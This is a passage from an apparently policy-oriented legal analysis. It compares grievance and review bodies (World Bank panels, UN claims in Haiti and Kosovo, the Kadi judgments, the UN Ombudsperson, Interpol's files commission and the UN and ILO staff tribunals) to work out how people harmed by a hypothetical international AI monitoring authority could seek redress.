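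#### What "non-regression" would require

The Boards promised that "non-regression" would guide the new policy, meaning that it should not weaken existing protections. This promise is hard to keep because the two bodies have different rules. Requiring Board approval for every investigation would leave people who complain about government projects no worse off, but people who can now use the CAO would lose the chance of an investigation without that approval. The promise can be kept for both groups only if the new body adopts whichever rule is better for complainants on each point. On follow-up, for example, Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* urges the World Bank Group to apply the CAO's monitoring to all its lending.

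A good procedure would also achieve little if the policies it applies became narrower. The IFC and MIGA are reviewing their social and environmental rules, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation notes that the review will determine which responsibilities the new body can examine. The Cambodian borrowers lost because the Board decided that the policy did not cover them, although the CAO's procedure had worked as intended until then.

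Civil society groups also objected to how the Boards reached their decision. The Bretton Woods Project complains that the Boards disclosed the task force's final report only after the vote, so outsiders could not check what had changed since the draft. It also quotes Danny Bradlow, a law professor, who doubts that the unit investigating complaints will be truly independent unless the Board appoints it and management has no say in its work. In June, Accountability Counsel (2026) and 59 other organisations called for a participatory and transparent process for choosing the new head. The CAO's policy already gives civil society a part in selecting its head. Witness Radio's *CSOs welcome the World Bank's accountability reform* quotes the campaigners as warning that they would treat any lower standard as a breach of the non-regression promise.

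The new policy was still in preparation on 1 October 2026. Until it takes effect, the existing bodies are supposed to continue under their old rules, and the World Bank Group said in June that the merger would not affect any active or pending case. Two weeks later, the Board suspended the ten microfinance cases. It did so by a separate decision, which formally kept to that statement, but the distinction is unlikely to help the borrowers who were waiting for an investigation.

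A mechanism can also be useless from the start if its rules for accepting complaints are too strict. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has invested more than 70 billion dollars in 364 projects over ten years. Its mechanism has accepted none of the 24 complaints filed, according to Recourse's *AIIB new accountability mechanism policy launches*.

### Haiti: the UN rejects the claims

The UN offered still less to the victims of its peacekeepers in Haiti. In October 2010 cholera broke out downstream from a UN base that housed troops from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the base had reached a river that people drank from and washed in. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill.

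In 2004 the UN agreed with Haiti's government that a claims commission would hear private claims against the peacekeeping mission, but nobody ever set it up. In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 cholera victims, asking for compensation, an apology, and clean water and sanitation. The UN replied 15 months later, in February 2013, that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing "political and policy matters". The UN had decided for itself that the claims fell outside its duty to settle private-law disputes. American courts then dismissed the victims' lawsuits because of the UN's immunity.

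In December 2016, after years of pressure, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's response but did not accept legal responsibility. The UN announced a plan of about $400 million to fight cholera and help the worst-affected communities, but the plan depended on voluntary donations, which covered only a small part of the cost. The victims never received individual compensation.

### Kosovo: a panel without power

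The UN governed Kosovo from 1999, after the war, so residents with a complaint against their government had to bring it against the UN. In 2006 the UN mission created a Human Rights Advisory Panel of three independent lawyers. It could review complaints on much broader grounds than the Inspection Panel, because it could apply the main human rights treaties as well as the mission's own rules.

Its best-known case concerned about 600 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian people who had lost their homes in the town of Mitrovica. The UN housed them in camps near a lead smelter and its waste heaps. The camps were meant to be temporary, but some families stayed for more than ten years. Many children had dangerous levels of lead in their blood, which can permanently damage the brain.

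In 2008, 138 of the residents complained to the panel. The following year the mission changed the rules so that the panel could not hear complaints from anyone who might still obtain compensation through the UN's own claims process. The panel had to close the case. The UN rejected the compensation claims in 2011, for much the same reason it later gave in Haiti. The panel then reopened the case, and in February 2016 it found that the mission had violated several rights, including the right to life. It recommended compensation and a public acknowledgement of responsibility.

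The UN expressed regret in 2017 but refused to pay individual compensation. It set up a voluntary fund for community projects, but donors gave almost nothing. The panel had ruled for the residents under stronger law than the World Bank applies to itself, but the UN did not have to act on its findings. The World Bank's management must at least respond to the Inspection Panel's findings with a plan, which it submits to governments that can reject it. That duty has probably helped complainants more than broader grounds of review would have.

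### Who might complain about an AI authority

An AI authority's decisions could harm many people besides the clinic's doctors and patients. It might order a shutdown of chips that also support a payment system, a school or an emergency call centre. Data-centre workers could lose their jobs. Inspectors might copy medical records by mistake. The worst harm would come from Protective Actions, since a strike on a data centre could kill night-shift workers or people living nearby.

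Under rules like the Inspection Panel's, the clinic's doctors and patients could easily show standing, because they share a concern and have suffered a harm. They would struggle to name a policy that the inspectors had broken. The treaty draft's rule on sensitive information would help patients whose records leaked, but the draft has no rule about keeping essential services running. An investigator would have to report that the inspectors sealed the hall and the clinic lost its records system, but that nobody broke any policy.

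The authority would therefore need written policies before a panel could be useful. One could require inspectors to find out who depends on a machine before they disconnect it, and to give hospitals and emergency services time to move their data. Others could cover how the authority handles personal records, restores services and pays compensation. In the case of the Narmada villagers who lost their homes, Morse could judge the Bank against its own resettlement policy, but the clinic would have no comparable policy to rely on.

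A developer could abuse a rule protecting essential services by renting space to a hospital in the hall where it plans a secret training run, then arguing that inspectors must leave the hall alone. The policy should therefore protect the hospital's data, not the hall. It could also require operators to keep such services on separate machines, which inspectors could leave running.

Speed is also a problem. The Inspection Panel's deadlines allow 57 working days before the Board considers an investigation, and a clinic without its records cannot wait that long. Even the carbon market's grievance panel, which normally has 14 days to respond, would be too slow. The clinic would do better with a complaints officer on the inspection team who could have a machine reconnected the same afternoon. The authority would be well placed to provide this remedy because its inspectors can always unseal part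 of a hall they have sealed, whereas the IFC has little influence once it has sold its shares. A panel would be more useful afterwards, if the same problem kept happening, because its findings could lead to better rules for every later inspection, as they did after the Uganda case.

None of this would do much for the families of people killed in a strike on a data centre. The attacking state would have caused the deaths, even if the Executive Council had recommended the attack. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the MIRI texts give the families no part in that review and no claim to compensation. If the families complained to the authority, it could reply, as the UN did to the Haitians, that their claims concerned political and policy matters. To prevent this, the treaty would have to require the authority to accept such claims, name an independent body to decide them and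 provide a fund that did not depend on donations.

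## Researchers placed on a list: the UN Ombudsperson, Interpol's files commission and the Kadi case

In the invented case, the head of the company's training team finds her name on the AI monitoring authority's list, though she may not have broken any rule. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It would let the authority track the jobs and whereabouts of people who once worked on restricted research, and of people who now work in "adjacent areas". It sets no time limit on tracking people who have left the field. If Anyone Builds It also suggests that states could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

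The draft leaves penalties for individuals to national law, but governments could add international sanctions, as they have done with nuclear scientists. In March 2007 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's nuclear weapons research. An AI researcher under similar sanctions could lose her bank account, her job and her freedom to travel. People named by international bodies have tried to clear themselves through the EU's courts, a UN Ombudsperson and a commission that checks Interpol's files.

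### The Kadi case

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so through a regulation that copied names from the UN list. Nobody told Kadi what he was supposed to have done. Only a government could ask the committee to remove him, and every committee member had to agree.

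Kadi could not sue the UN, so he challenged the EU's regulation. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required. On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, disagreed and annulled the regulation as far as it applied to him.

The judges in *Kadi* reasoned that the EU's treaties guarantee fundamental rights and that no other international agreement can set those guarantees aside. Every EU act must therefore respect those rights, even one that carries out a UN decision. The EU did not have to warn Kadi before freezing his money, because a warning would have given him time to move it. But it had to give him its reasons soon afterwards and never did, so he could not answer the allegations and judges could not review them. The Court found that this breached his rights to be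 heard, to effective judicial review and to property.

The Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission obtained a summary of the reasons from the UN, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The European Court of Justice upheld that result on 18 July 2013.

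In the second judgment, the court explained how closely judges must examine a listing. The EU must show that at least one of its reasons has a solid factual basis. It may withhold evidence, but the judges must then decide on what it has produced. They may examine secret material without showing it to the claimant, though they must consider whether a summary would be enough for him to respond. In Kadi's case, the UN had given the EU no evidence beyond its summary of reasons for listing him. One allegation was too vague to answer, and the EU could not support the others once he had denied them in detail.

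#### What changed at the UN

In December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. At first the Ombudsperson could collect information and set out the arguments, but could not recommend an outcome. The lower EU court held in 2010 that this was not effective judicial protection, because removal still needed the agreement of the whole committee. In June 2011 the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend outcomes and made recommendations for removal hard to block.

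Judges in Canada and Britain had added to the pressure from Kadi's lawsuits by criticising the list or striking down the national measures that enforced it. But given the dates, the Council probably would not have moved so far without the risk that European courts would stop enforcing its sanctions. Kadi himself benefited from the new procedure. The committee removed him from the list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson had reviewed his case and nine months before his final victory in court.

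#### Can regional courts undo global measures?

Critics of the Kadi judgments object that the Security Council's measures are supposed to apply everywhere. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties. The critics argue that if each region's judges could lift sanctions by their own standards, suspects would move their money to the most lenient region, and EU governments would have to disobey either the Council or their own judges.

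The objection is stronger for AI researchers because, unlike money in a frozen account, a researcher could move to a region whose judges had stopped the monitoring and take her knowledge with her.

In its summary of the 2008 judgment, the European Court of Justice replied that it reviews only the EU act that carries out a UN resolution, and that annulling this act does not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. This is formally correct, but it would not help a government that had to release someone's money against the Security Council's orders.

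A better answer to the objection is that Kadi's assets in the EU stayed frozen until the UN removed him from its list. The first judgment allowed time for a new listing, and the second, which annulled that listing, could not take effect before the appeal ended. The Court's test is also fairly easy to meet if the evidence is good, since one well-supported reason is enough. An AI authority with a sound case against a researcher would have little trouble meeting it, unless the evidence came from a government that refused to show it to a judge.

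### The UN Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson deals only with the UN's list for ISIL (also called Islamic State) and Al-Qaida, so Fakhrizadeh could not have applied. People on other UN lists can go to a Focal Point, an office that passes their requests to governments but cannot recommend removal.

Petitioners apply in their own name, without needing a government to take up their case. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is now a "reasonable and credible basis" for keeping the person on the list. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that this is not a review of the original decision. A petitioner can therefore get off the list, but will not get a ruling that the committee was wrong to put him on it.

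The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) gives the dates for the petition of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman who had served a long sentence for his part in an armed gang in the 1990s. They show how long the stages take.

| Stage | Time allowed | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments | 4 months, or up to 6 | 6 months |
| The Ombudsperson talks to the petitioner and writes a report | 2 months, or up to 4 | 4 months |
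| The committee considers the report | About a month after translation | 8 weeks |
| A recommended removal takes effect | 60 days | 60 days |

The Ombudsperson's power comes from the last stage of the process. A recommendation to remove someone from the list takes effect automatically 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep the person listed or one member refers the case to the Security Council. The Council then has another 60 days to decide, and the sanctions stay in force during that time. The five permanent members have vetoes there, so one of them could use a referral to block the removal. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson reported on its website during Richard Malanjum's term, which began in February 2022, that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

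A recommendation against the petitioner takes effect faster than one in the petitioner's favour. In three recent cases that ended in refusal, the committee confirmed the listing on the day it heard the Ombudsperson's report. The five cases it decided between July 2024 and March 2025 each took 12 to 14 months from start to decision.

#### Who succeeds

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 petitions through the full procedure. It granted 72 (69 per cent) and refused 33. It removed another petitioner from its sanctions list on 9 June 2025, according to a UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

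The success rate has fallen sharply since 2021. At the end of that year, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) counted 65 successes in 88 cases, or 74 per cent. Only seven of the next 17 petitioners succeeded. One likely explanation is that the first wave included many people governments had listed hastily after the attacks of September 2001, and that the cases against those who remain are stronger. A new AI list might follow the same pattern, with most of its errors in the first few years, so a review procedure would be most useful if it existed from the start.

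Few people apply to the UN Ombudsperson. The office had accepted 112 petitions in about 15 years, and Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, suspected that many people on the list did not know they could ask for a review. An AI authority could avoid this problem by including instructions for objecting in the letter it sends to tell researchers they are on its list.

#### Independence

The Ombudsperson must not take instructions from any government, but depends on the UN Secretariat for staff, money and a contract. Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, held the post as a consultant, and his contract depended on the UN's budget. He reported in 2024 that these arrangements did not resolve the "underlying structural problems" behind doubts about the office's autonomy. The post has no deputy, so when it is vacant, nobody clearly protects the staff's independence.

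The UN's cash shortage made this worse. The Secretariat told Malanjum it had no money for a trip to interview one petitioner, and the committee had to extend the deadline by two months. Slow translation delayed both the acceptance of new petitions and the committee's decisions. Malanjum resigned effective 1 October 2025. His predecessor had also resigned, in December 2021, and the post was then vacant for about two months.

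The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows that the committee had no chair that month and that the Council's president signed a letter in the chair's place. By August, the deadlock over who should lead the sanctions committees had lasted eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The 60-day rule only partly protects petitioners from such disputes. It prevents one hostile government from keeping someone on the list by withholding its consent, but the 60 days do not begin until the committee has dealt with the report.

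#### Secret evidence

Governments often list people based on intelligence. By March 2025 the Ombudsperson's office had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, and one more for a single case. Even then, the Ombudsperson must respect any confidentiality rules the government sets. Some governments send detailed information, while others send only their opinion on whether the person should stay on the list. In the two cases that ended between March and September 2024, seven governments did not answer.

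Since June 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's full report, with passages blacked out for security, instead of only a summary. This is an improvement, but the report arrives after the committee's decision, so it is more useful for applying again than for answering the evidence the first time. During the review, petitioners depend on what the Ombudsperson can tell them in questions and interviews.

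Withholding evidence from the listed person would be a serious weakness in a dispute about AI research. Suppose a government told the authority that a researcher who led AI training had secretly worked on a banned method, but would not reveal its source. The Ombudsperson could ask her about the method without saying who had accused her or when the work supposedly took place. Without the date, she might not realize that she had an alibi. A new review body could reduce the problem by letting lawyers with security clearance see the evidence on her behalf.

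#### The 60-day rule in an AI treaty

The Executive Council in the If Anyone Builds It draft has 15 members, like the UN committee, so the rule would work much the same there. The November agreement starts with only two Council members, the United States and China, which would make the rule far more generous to listed researchers. Once a reviewer had recommended removing a researcher, she would stay on the list only if both countries objected, so either could secure her removal. They might accept this for their own scientists but would probably want a right to refer difficult cases elsewhere, and the agreement has no higher body that could take them.

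### Interpol's Commission for the Control of Files

Interpol passes information between the police forces of its 196 member countries. Its best-known tool is the red notice, a request to police worldwide to find someone and, where national law allows, hold the person for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, but governments sometimes try to use it against opponents abroad. For example, *CCF launches new online portal* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that UN experts reported in March 2026 on Nicaragua's alleged use of Interpol's channels.

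An AI authority's files on researchers would resemble Interpol's more than the UN's list. The UN publishes its list because banks need to know whose money to freeze. Interpol publishes only some of its notices, and travellers may first learn of a notice about them at a border. A researcher might likewise suspect that the authority was monitoring her but have no proof.

The commission therefore gives people a way to find out whether they are on file, which the Ombudsperson does not need to do. They can ask whether Interpol has processed data about them, and can ask for its deletion (INTERPOL, 2025). Before disclosing anything, the commission consults the country that supplied the data. That country can object on grounds such as national security or the secrecy of an investigation, so some applicants never get a clear answer.

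#### Powers and deadlines

The commission dates from 1984, but the statute that took effect in March 2017 made it much more like a court. A five-member Requests Chamber decides individual cases. It can order Interpol to disclose, correct or delete data, and its decisions are final and binding on the organisation. Interpol's staff normally have a month to carry them out. The chamber can also order temporary measures at any point, such as blocking access to a red notice while it considers whether the notice is lawful.

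The 2017 statute gives the chamber four months to decide a request for access and nine months to decide a request for correction or deletion. Both periods start when the chamber accepts the request as admissible. The chamber can extend them in exceptional circumstances. An applicant who later discovers an important new fact can ask for a revision within six months of the discovery.

Interpol's members amended the commission's statute in November 2025, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). A further review was open for contributions in February 2026, so applicants should check the current text before relying on the 2017 deadlines. Since 26 March 2026, the commission has accepted requests only through an online portal.

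Interpol's files commission considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session and received a record 2,586 admissible ones in 2024, according to *Lyon, France*, a summary of the commission's annual report by the law firm Estlund Law. The 2024 total is about 23 times the number of requests the UN Ombudsperson had accepted since 2010, although many of the commission's were only requests for access.

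The commission may be struggling to keep up with its cases. ECBA (2026), an association of European criminal lawyers, drew on its members' experience of such cases to propose reforms, and put delays and disclosure first. It also discussed pre-emptive requests, which people make when they expect a government to seek a notice against them. A similar right would help a researcher who had just resigned from a suspected project and wanted to explain her past work before the authority opened a file.

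The commission can make Interpol delete a red notice, but it cannot cancel the arrest warrant behind the notice or search every national police computer for copies. A person who wins may still be arrested in the country that asked for the notice, or in another country that has not updated its records.

### A researcher who disputes being monitored

A listed researcher can use these routes without her government acting for her, which a company cannot do under most treaties. The routes suit different kinds of complaint.

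| | EU courts | UN Ombudsperson | Interpol's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | People whom an EU measure directly affects | People and organisations on one UN list | Anyone who wants to know about or remove their data |
| What does the reviewer examine? | Respect for rights, and the factual basis | Whether there is a reasonable and credible basis now | Whether Interpol's rules allow the data |
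| How long does it take? | Kadi's first case took nearly seven years | 12 to 14 months in recent cases | 4 months for access and 9 for deletion under the 2017 statute |
| Does a complaint suspend the measure? | Only if a judge orders it | No | Only if the commission orders it |
| What follows from success? | The EU measure is void | Removal after 60 days, unless the committee or Council prevents it | Interpol must correct or delete the data |

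Suppose the training leader says the authority has confused her with someone else. A procedure like Interpol's would serve her best, because it can correct a file as well as delete it. She could be out of work for the nine months the procedure could take, so she would want a temporary order hiding the entry from employers and border guards.

If the researcher did work on restricted research but left the field years ago, the Ombudsperson's test would help her more. The test concerns the present, so she could argue that her past work does not make her a risk now. Dumont came off the list despite his conviction. She would find the test harder to meet if past work were the AI authority's only criterion, since she cannot change her past. The treaty would have to say what the monitoring was meant to prevent, so that a reviewer could ask whether monitoring her still served that purpose. Interpol's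 practice of reviewing stored data after five years would also help, because the authority would have to justify keeping her file without her having to complain.

She might instead accept every fact in her file and object that nobody should track her movements at all. Neither the Ombudsperson nor Interpol's commission could do much about that objection, because both apply the rules of the system that created them. A court could consider whether the tracking was a proportionate limit on her right to privacy, but she would have to challenge, as Kadi did, whatever her own government or the EU had done to carry out the authority's decision. The treaty draft obliges member states to help with the monitoring, so she could often challenge a measure such as an order to a phone company to hand over her location. If the authority's staff tracked her without a state's help, the authority's immunity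 would probably defeat her lawsuit.

Her options would therefore depend heavily on where she lives. A researcher in Paris could use the reasoning in *Kadi*, while one in Shenzhen would depend on Chinese judges and one in San Francisco on American ones. Of the three, the EU's courts are also the most promising for compensation. They upheld an award of 50,000 euros to an Iranian company for the damage that wrongful EU sanctions had done to its reputation. But the award came about three and a half years after the listing, the appeals ended about six years after it, and the company got nothing for its lost business.

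Getting off the authority's list would not remove a researcher from any national list that had copied it. Governments can also list people on their own initiative. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a judge at the International Criminal Court, over a ruling that authorised an investigation into American personnel in Afghanistan, according to Global Sanctions' *US sanctions ICC judges including former UN sanctions Ombudsperson Kimberley Prost* (2025). Prost had been the first UN Ombudsperson, but that office could not help her because it has no power over national sanctions.

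## Inspectors and other staff: the administrative tribunals

The inspector in the invented case, who lost his job for refusing to sign the report on the visit, has a better-established route than the other complainants. Most international organisations let their staff take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal, whose judgments bind the organisation. Without one, the staff of an immune organisation would have to accept its own ruling on their complaints. The League of Nations set up a tribunal so that neither side would judge its own case, according to Union Syndicale Fédérale's *ILO Tribunal*. A tribunal also helps the organisation keep its immunity, as the European Space Agency's appeals board did in *Waite and Kennedy*.

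### The ILO's tribunal

The League's tribunal passed to the ILO in 1946 and now serves many other organisations. Under the *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, an organisation joins by sending the ILO a declaration accepting the tribunal's jurisdiction, which the ILO's Governing Body must approve. Any intergovernmental body may apply, so an AI monitoring authority could do so as soon as it had staff. The ILO (2015) counted 59 organisations, including itself, and the number has stayed at roughly 60. Members include the IAEA, the OPCW and Interpol. The tribunal has decided 74 cases brought against the OPCW and 74 against Interpol, according to the encyclopedia article *Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*.

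The tribunal has seven judges of different nationalities, all qualified for the highest courts of their countries. Three of them normally hear a case, and they may decide it on the documents alone.

An employee must first use any appeal the employer's staff rules provide, and then has 90 days from the employer's final decision to file a complaint with the tribunal. If the employer leaves a claim unanswered for 60 days, the employee can go to the tribunal without a decision. Filing does not suspend the employer's decision, so a dismissed inspector remains dismissed while the judges consider the case.

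If a staff member wins, the tribunal must cancel the decision or order the employer to meet its obligation. If that is not "possible or advisable", the tribunal awards money instead, and the Statute sets no upper limit on the amount. Neither side can appeal.

Most staff who bring complaints lose. The *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review*, by FICSA, a federation of staff associations, lists outcomes from a 2007 session. In one run of 21 judgments, staff won five, with awards ranging from 5,000 dollars in damages to two years' salary. An IAEA employee who had challenged a disciplinary measure was among those who lost. The sample is small and old, but more recent UN figures look similar.

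### The UN's two tribunals

The UN has had its own two-level system since July 2009. A staff member normally first asks a unit in the UN's management department to review the decision, though disciplinary cases like the inspector's skip this step. The staff member can then take the case to the Dispute Tribunal, and either side can appeal its ruling to the Appeals Tribunal. This gives staff and employer the equal access that the International Court of Justice in 2012 found missing from the ILO's old procedure.

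Some smaller organisations use only the upper level, the UN Appeals Tribunal. The International Seabed Authority, for example, has its own appeals board for staff. In October 2025 the Tribunal reversed one of that board's decisions and told it to consider the employee's case on the merits, according to the *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025).

| | ILO tribunal | UN tribunals |
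|---|---|---|
| Deadline for filing | 90 days after the employer's final decision | 90 days after the management review, or after the decision itself in disciplinary cases |
| Can the loser appeal? | No | Yes |
| If a dismissal was unlawful | The tribunal cancels it, unless that is not possible or advisable | The tribunal cancels it, but the employer may pay compensation instead |
| Limit on compensation | None in the Statute | Normally two years' net base salary |

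In 2023 the Dispute Tribunal closed 204 cases and issued 145 judgments, and the Appeals Tribunal issued 97 judgments (United Nations, 2024). The Dispute Tribunal dismissed 138 of its 204 cases, or 68 per cent. The other 66 include cases that the parties settled or dropped, so counting them all as wins would overstate how often staff succeed. *Administration de la justice à l'Organisation des Nations Unies* (United Nations, 2024) gives a closer measure. Of 92 cases against the UN Secretariat that ended in 2023 after a management review, staff won 14 outright and six in part, and another 17 ended in a settlement or withdrawal.

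The management review rarely reverses a decision, but it ends many disputes. In 2023 the Secretariat's reviewers upheld 277 decisions, reversed 11 and resolved 97 requests in other ways. By the end of the year, 82 per cent of that year's requests had not led to a court case.

Many claims fail for reasons unrelated to their merits. Between 2009 and 2023 the Dispute Tribunal rejected 1,303 applications as inadmissible, mostly because the employee had not asked for a management review or because there was no administrative decision to challenge. The tribunal found 42 per cent of cases inadmissible when staff represented themselves, compared with 15 per cent when the UN's legal assistance office represented them. That office probably turns away weak cases, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, free legal advice would be a cheap way to make any review procedure more useful to people who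 aren't lawyers.

### Paying a dismissed employee to stay away

The UN's limit on compensation matters more for an inspector than for most staff. When the UN Dispute Tribunal cancels a dismissal, it must also set a sum that the employer may pay instead of taking the person back. In March 2022 the tribunal cancelled the World Meteorological Organization's unlawful dismissal of Angioli Rolli, but let the organisation pay him up to two years' net base salary instead of reinstating him (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2022). Both sides appealed against the remedy, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2023-UNAT-1346* (2023).

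Judges at the UN Dispute Tribunal can award more than two years' salary in exceptional cases. In one such case, the claimant asked for more than 13 years' pay, but the judges added only two months to the two years, because the proceedings had taken so long (UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2011/131* (2011)). The ILO's tribunal can award much more. FICSA's *October 2016 Tips and Information Newsletter* (2016) describes an award of five years' pay, less what the employee had earned elsewhere.

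An article in UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, argues that the UN's rule is unfair because international officials often become too specialised to find other work. The UN's record of governments' discussions of the system in late 2025 includes the opposing view that reinstatement is hard to carry out after a long delay. The governments' legal committee asked the Secretariat how often it reinstates people and how often it pays them instead.

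Paying compensation instead of reinstating a dismissed employee may be sensible when a manager and an accountant can no longer work together. But if the employee is an inspector, this option would let the AI authority remove him for refusing to change his findings, at a cost of about two years' salary. An authority that feared embarrassment might willingly pay that. The AI treaty should therefore follow the ILO's rule, or at least take away the employer's choice when an inspector is dismissed because of his findings.

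### What the inspector's case could reveal

Neither system can hear a complaint from a state, a company or a member of the public about what an organisation has done. A company can go to the ILO's tribunal only over a contract with the ILO itself that names the tribunal. Staff can challenge only decisions that affect their own terms of appointment, according to a digest of recent cases by the law firm Modulaw (2025), so they can't ask either system to review an inspection order as such.

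Staff may be unable to challenge even a rule about staff until their employer applies it to someone. *What Dispute Tribunal Reveals About the UN Internal Justice System* (Abdellaoui, 2026) criticises a judgment that dismissed a challenge by 438 employees because it was collective and aimed at a general rule. If an AI authority adopted a rule letting managers rewrite inspection reports, its inspectors might be unable to challenge the rule until one of them was penalised for resisting it.

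That inspector's case could still reveal a good deal about the inspection. Suppose he measured the power use of the second data centre and concluded that its chips were serving customers, not training a model. A superior removes the measurements from the report. The inspector refuses to sign the new version, and the authority dismisses him for disobedience.

The tribunal would have to decide whether the inspector had committed misconduct by refusing his superior's instruction, though it could not decide whether the authority should have ordered the inspection. The authority would have to prove the misconduct. The ILO's tribunal requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in disciplinary cases, and the UN's tribunals require clear and convincing evidence for a dismissal. The judges would therefore want to know what the superior had removed and why. If the instruction was improper, the inspector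 was entitled to refuse it, and the judges could annul the dismissal. Their published reasons might then state that the authority had suppressed evidence that favoured the company.

Even the head of an organisation can bring such a case. In 2003 the ILO's tribunal annulled the dismissal of José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, whom the member states had voted out the previous year under American pressure.

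The host state could use the judgment as evidence in an arbitration, and the Executive Council would find it harder to defend a finding of breach based on the report. The judgment would not correct the report or lift the pause. The company would have no right to take part or to see the inspector's file, and the tribunal might keep technical details out of the published version. The judgment would also come long after the twelve-day run was due to end, so it would be more useful against sanctions than against the pause.

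#### Protection before and after dismissal

An inspector under pressure might want protection before he is dismissed. UN staff who believe they are suffering retaliation for reporting misconduct can ask the organisation's Ethics Office for help. In 2023 the office completed 40 preliminary reviews and found a credible case of retaliation in only two. Most of the underlying allegations concerned ordinary workplace conflicts, so an inspector with a written instruction to delete measurements should have a better chance of such a finding.

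Some inspectors might have no tribunal to hear their complaints. An AI authority would probably borrow engineers from governments or hire them through contractors, and they might not count as its staff. The UN's Dispute Tribunal is closed to consultants, contractors and interns. Governments have encouraged the UN to develop a quicker and simpler form of arbitration for such people, according to a draft letter by the United Nations (2025), but were still discussing how to make it affordable. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by letting everyone who inspects a site for the authority bring complaints as if they were its staff.

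### What a wider review body could copy

Staff tribunals show that an organisation can keep its immunity and still accept binding judgments. Under the ILO's system, the defendant organisation pays for the hearings and any compensation from its own budget. A body that reviewed pauses could work the same way, which would give the AI authority a financial reason to correct its mistakes early. An organisation may still ignore a judgment, though. FICSA's *Proving abuse of authority* reports that the EU's military force in Bosnia and Herzegovina ignored two final and binding judgments from 2023 in favour of former employees.

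The UN tribunals' practice of publishing their reasons is also worth copying. Their judgments are in a searchable database, so employees and managers can see how judges decided similar cases. An AI company would benefit from knowing what evidence had persuaded reviewers that a model was new.

The fixed deadlines bind the employee who files a complaint and the employer who must answer a claim, but the Statute of the ILO's tribunal sets no time limit for the judges. A body reviewing a pause would need a deadline for its own decision.

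The UN's experience gives some reason to expect few baseless complaints. Its tribunals ordered claimants to pay costs for abusing the process in only 16 cases between 2009 and 2023, and the Secretary-General considers frivolous litigation negligible. AI companies might file more baseless complaints, because they have more money than most UN employees and more to gain from delay.

#### Delay

The Dispute Tribunal's backlog fell from 404 cases at the end of 2018 to 116 at the end of 2023. The UN adopted a plan for clearing old cases and relied heavily on half-time judges, whom the tribunal's president can send for three months to whichever office needs them. These judges handled 40 per cent of the cases closed in 2023. The backlog also shrank because staff filed fewer cases. Fourteen of the remaining cases had been open for more than 400 days, and a cash shortage had left posts in the tribunals'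 offices vacant. Appeals add more time, and losing parties had appealed against at least four of the first six judgments of 2026, according to the United Nations' *UN Dispute Tribunal Judgments* (2026).

The ILO's tribunal took on more organisations without a matching increase in judges or sessions, as SUEPO, the European Patent Office's staff union, complained in *Managing the ILO Administrative Tribunal's workload*. The ILO's Governing Body asked for a study of the problem in 2015, but the Statute still provides for seven judges. An AI authority that joined would add its cases to the tribunal's workload.

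#### Employers that change tribunals

An organisation that dislikes its tribunal can switch to another. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, was the defendant in 77 judgments of the ILO's tribunal, but by 2025 its staff were taking appeals to the UN Appeals Tribunal. The agency may not have switched to escape unwelcome judgments, but an employer that can choose its tribunal might be tempted to look for one that costs it less.

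The ILO's rules now require an organisation to withdraw from the tribunal openly and in good faith. The body that accepted the tribunal, or its successor, must make the decision, and the organisation must promise to obey judgments in pending cases. Where appropriate, it should also give its reasons, name the replacement and describe any consultation with staff. The Governing Body then consults the tribunal and confirms the date of departure, but cannot refuse the withdrawal. An AI treaty could protect staff better by naming the tribunal in its text, so that the authority could not switch tribunals without a treaty amendment.

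#### Choosing judges

Judges of the ILO's tribunal used to serve three-year terms, according to IW:LEARN's *ILO Administrative Tribunal*, an older guide for staff of the Pan American Health Organization. A judge who wanted another term therefore soon needed the approval of the ILO, which could be a defendant in that judge's court. The Amsterdam International Law Clinic found the Statute "significantly deficient" in safeguards for judges' independence. The amended Statute gives judges five-year terms, renewable once, and forbids them to take instructions. These changes reduce the problem, but a judge in a first term may still hope to please the ILO's conference, which decides on renewal.

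The UN's rules are better. Its judges serve a single seven-year term, so they don't depend on anyone for reappointment. An Internal Justice Council, whose members include nominees of both staff and management, assesses candidates before the General Assembly appoints the judges. In an AI authority, the governments that ordered inspections would probably also appoint the judges, so a single term and independent vetting would matter even more.

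## Setting up a review body for an AI monitoring authority

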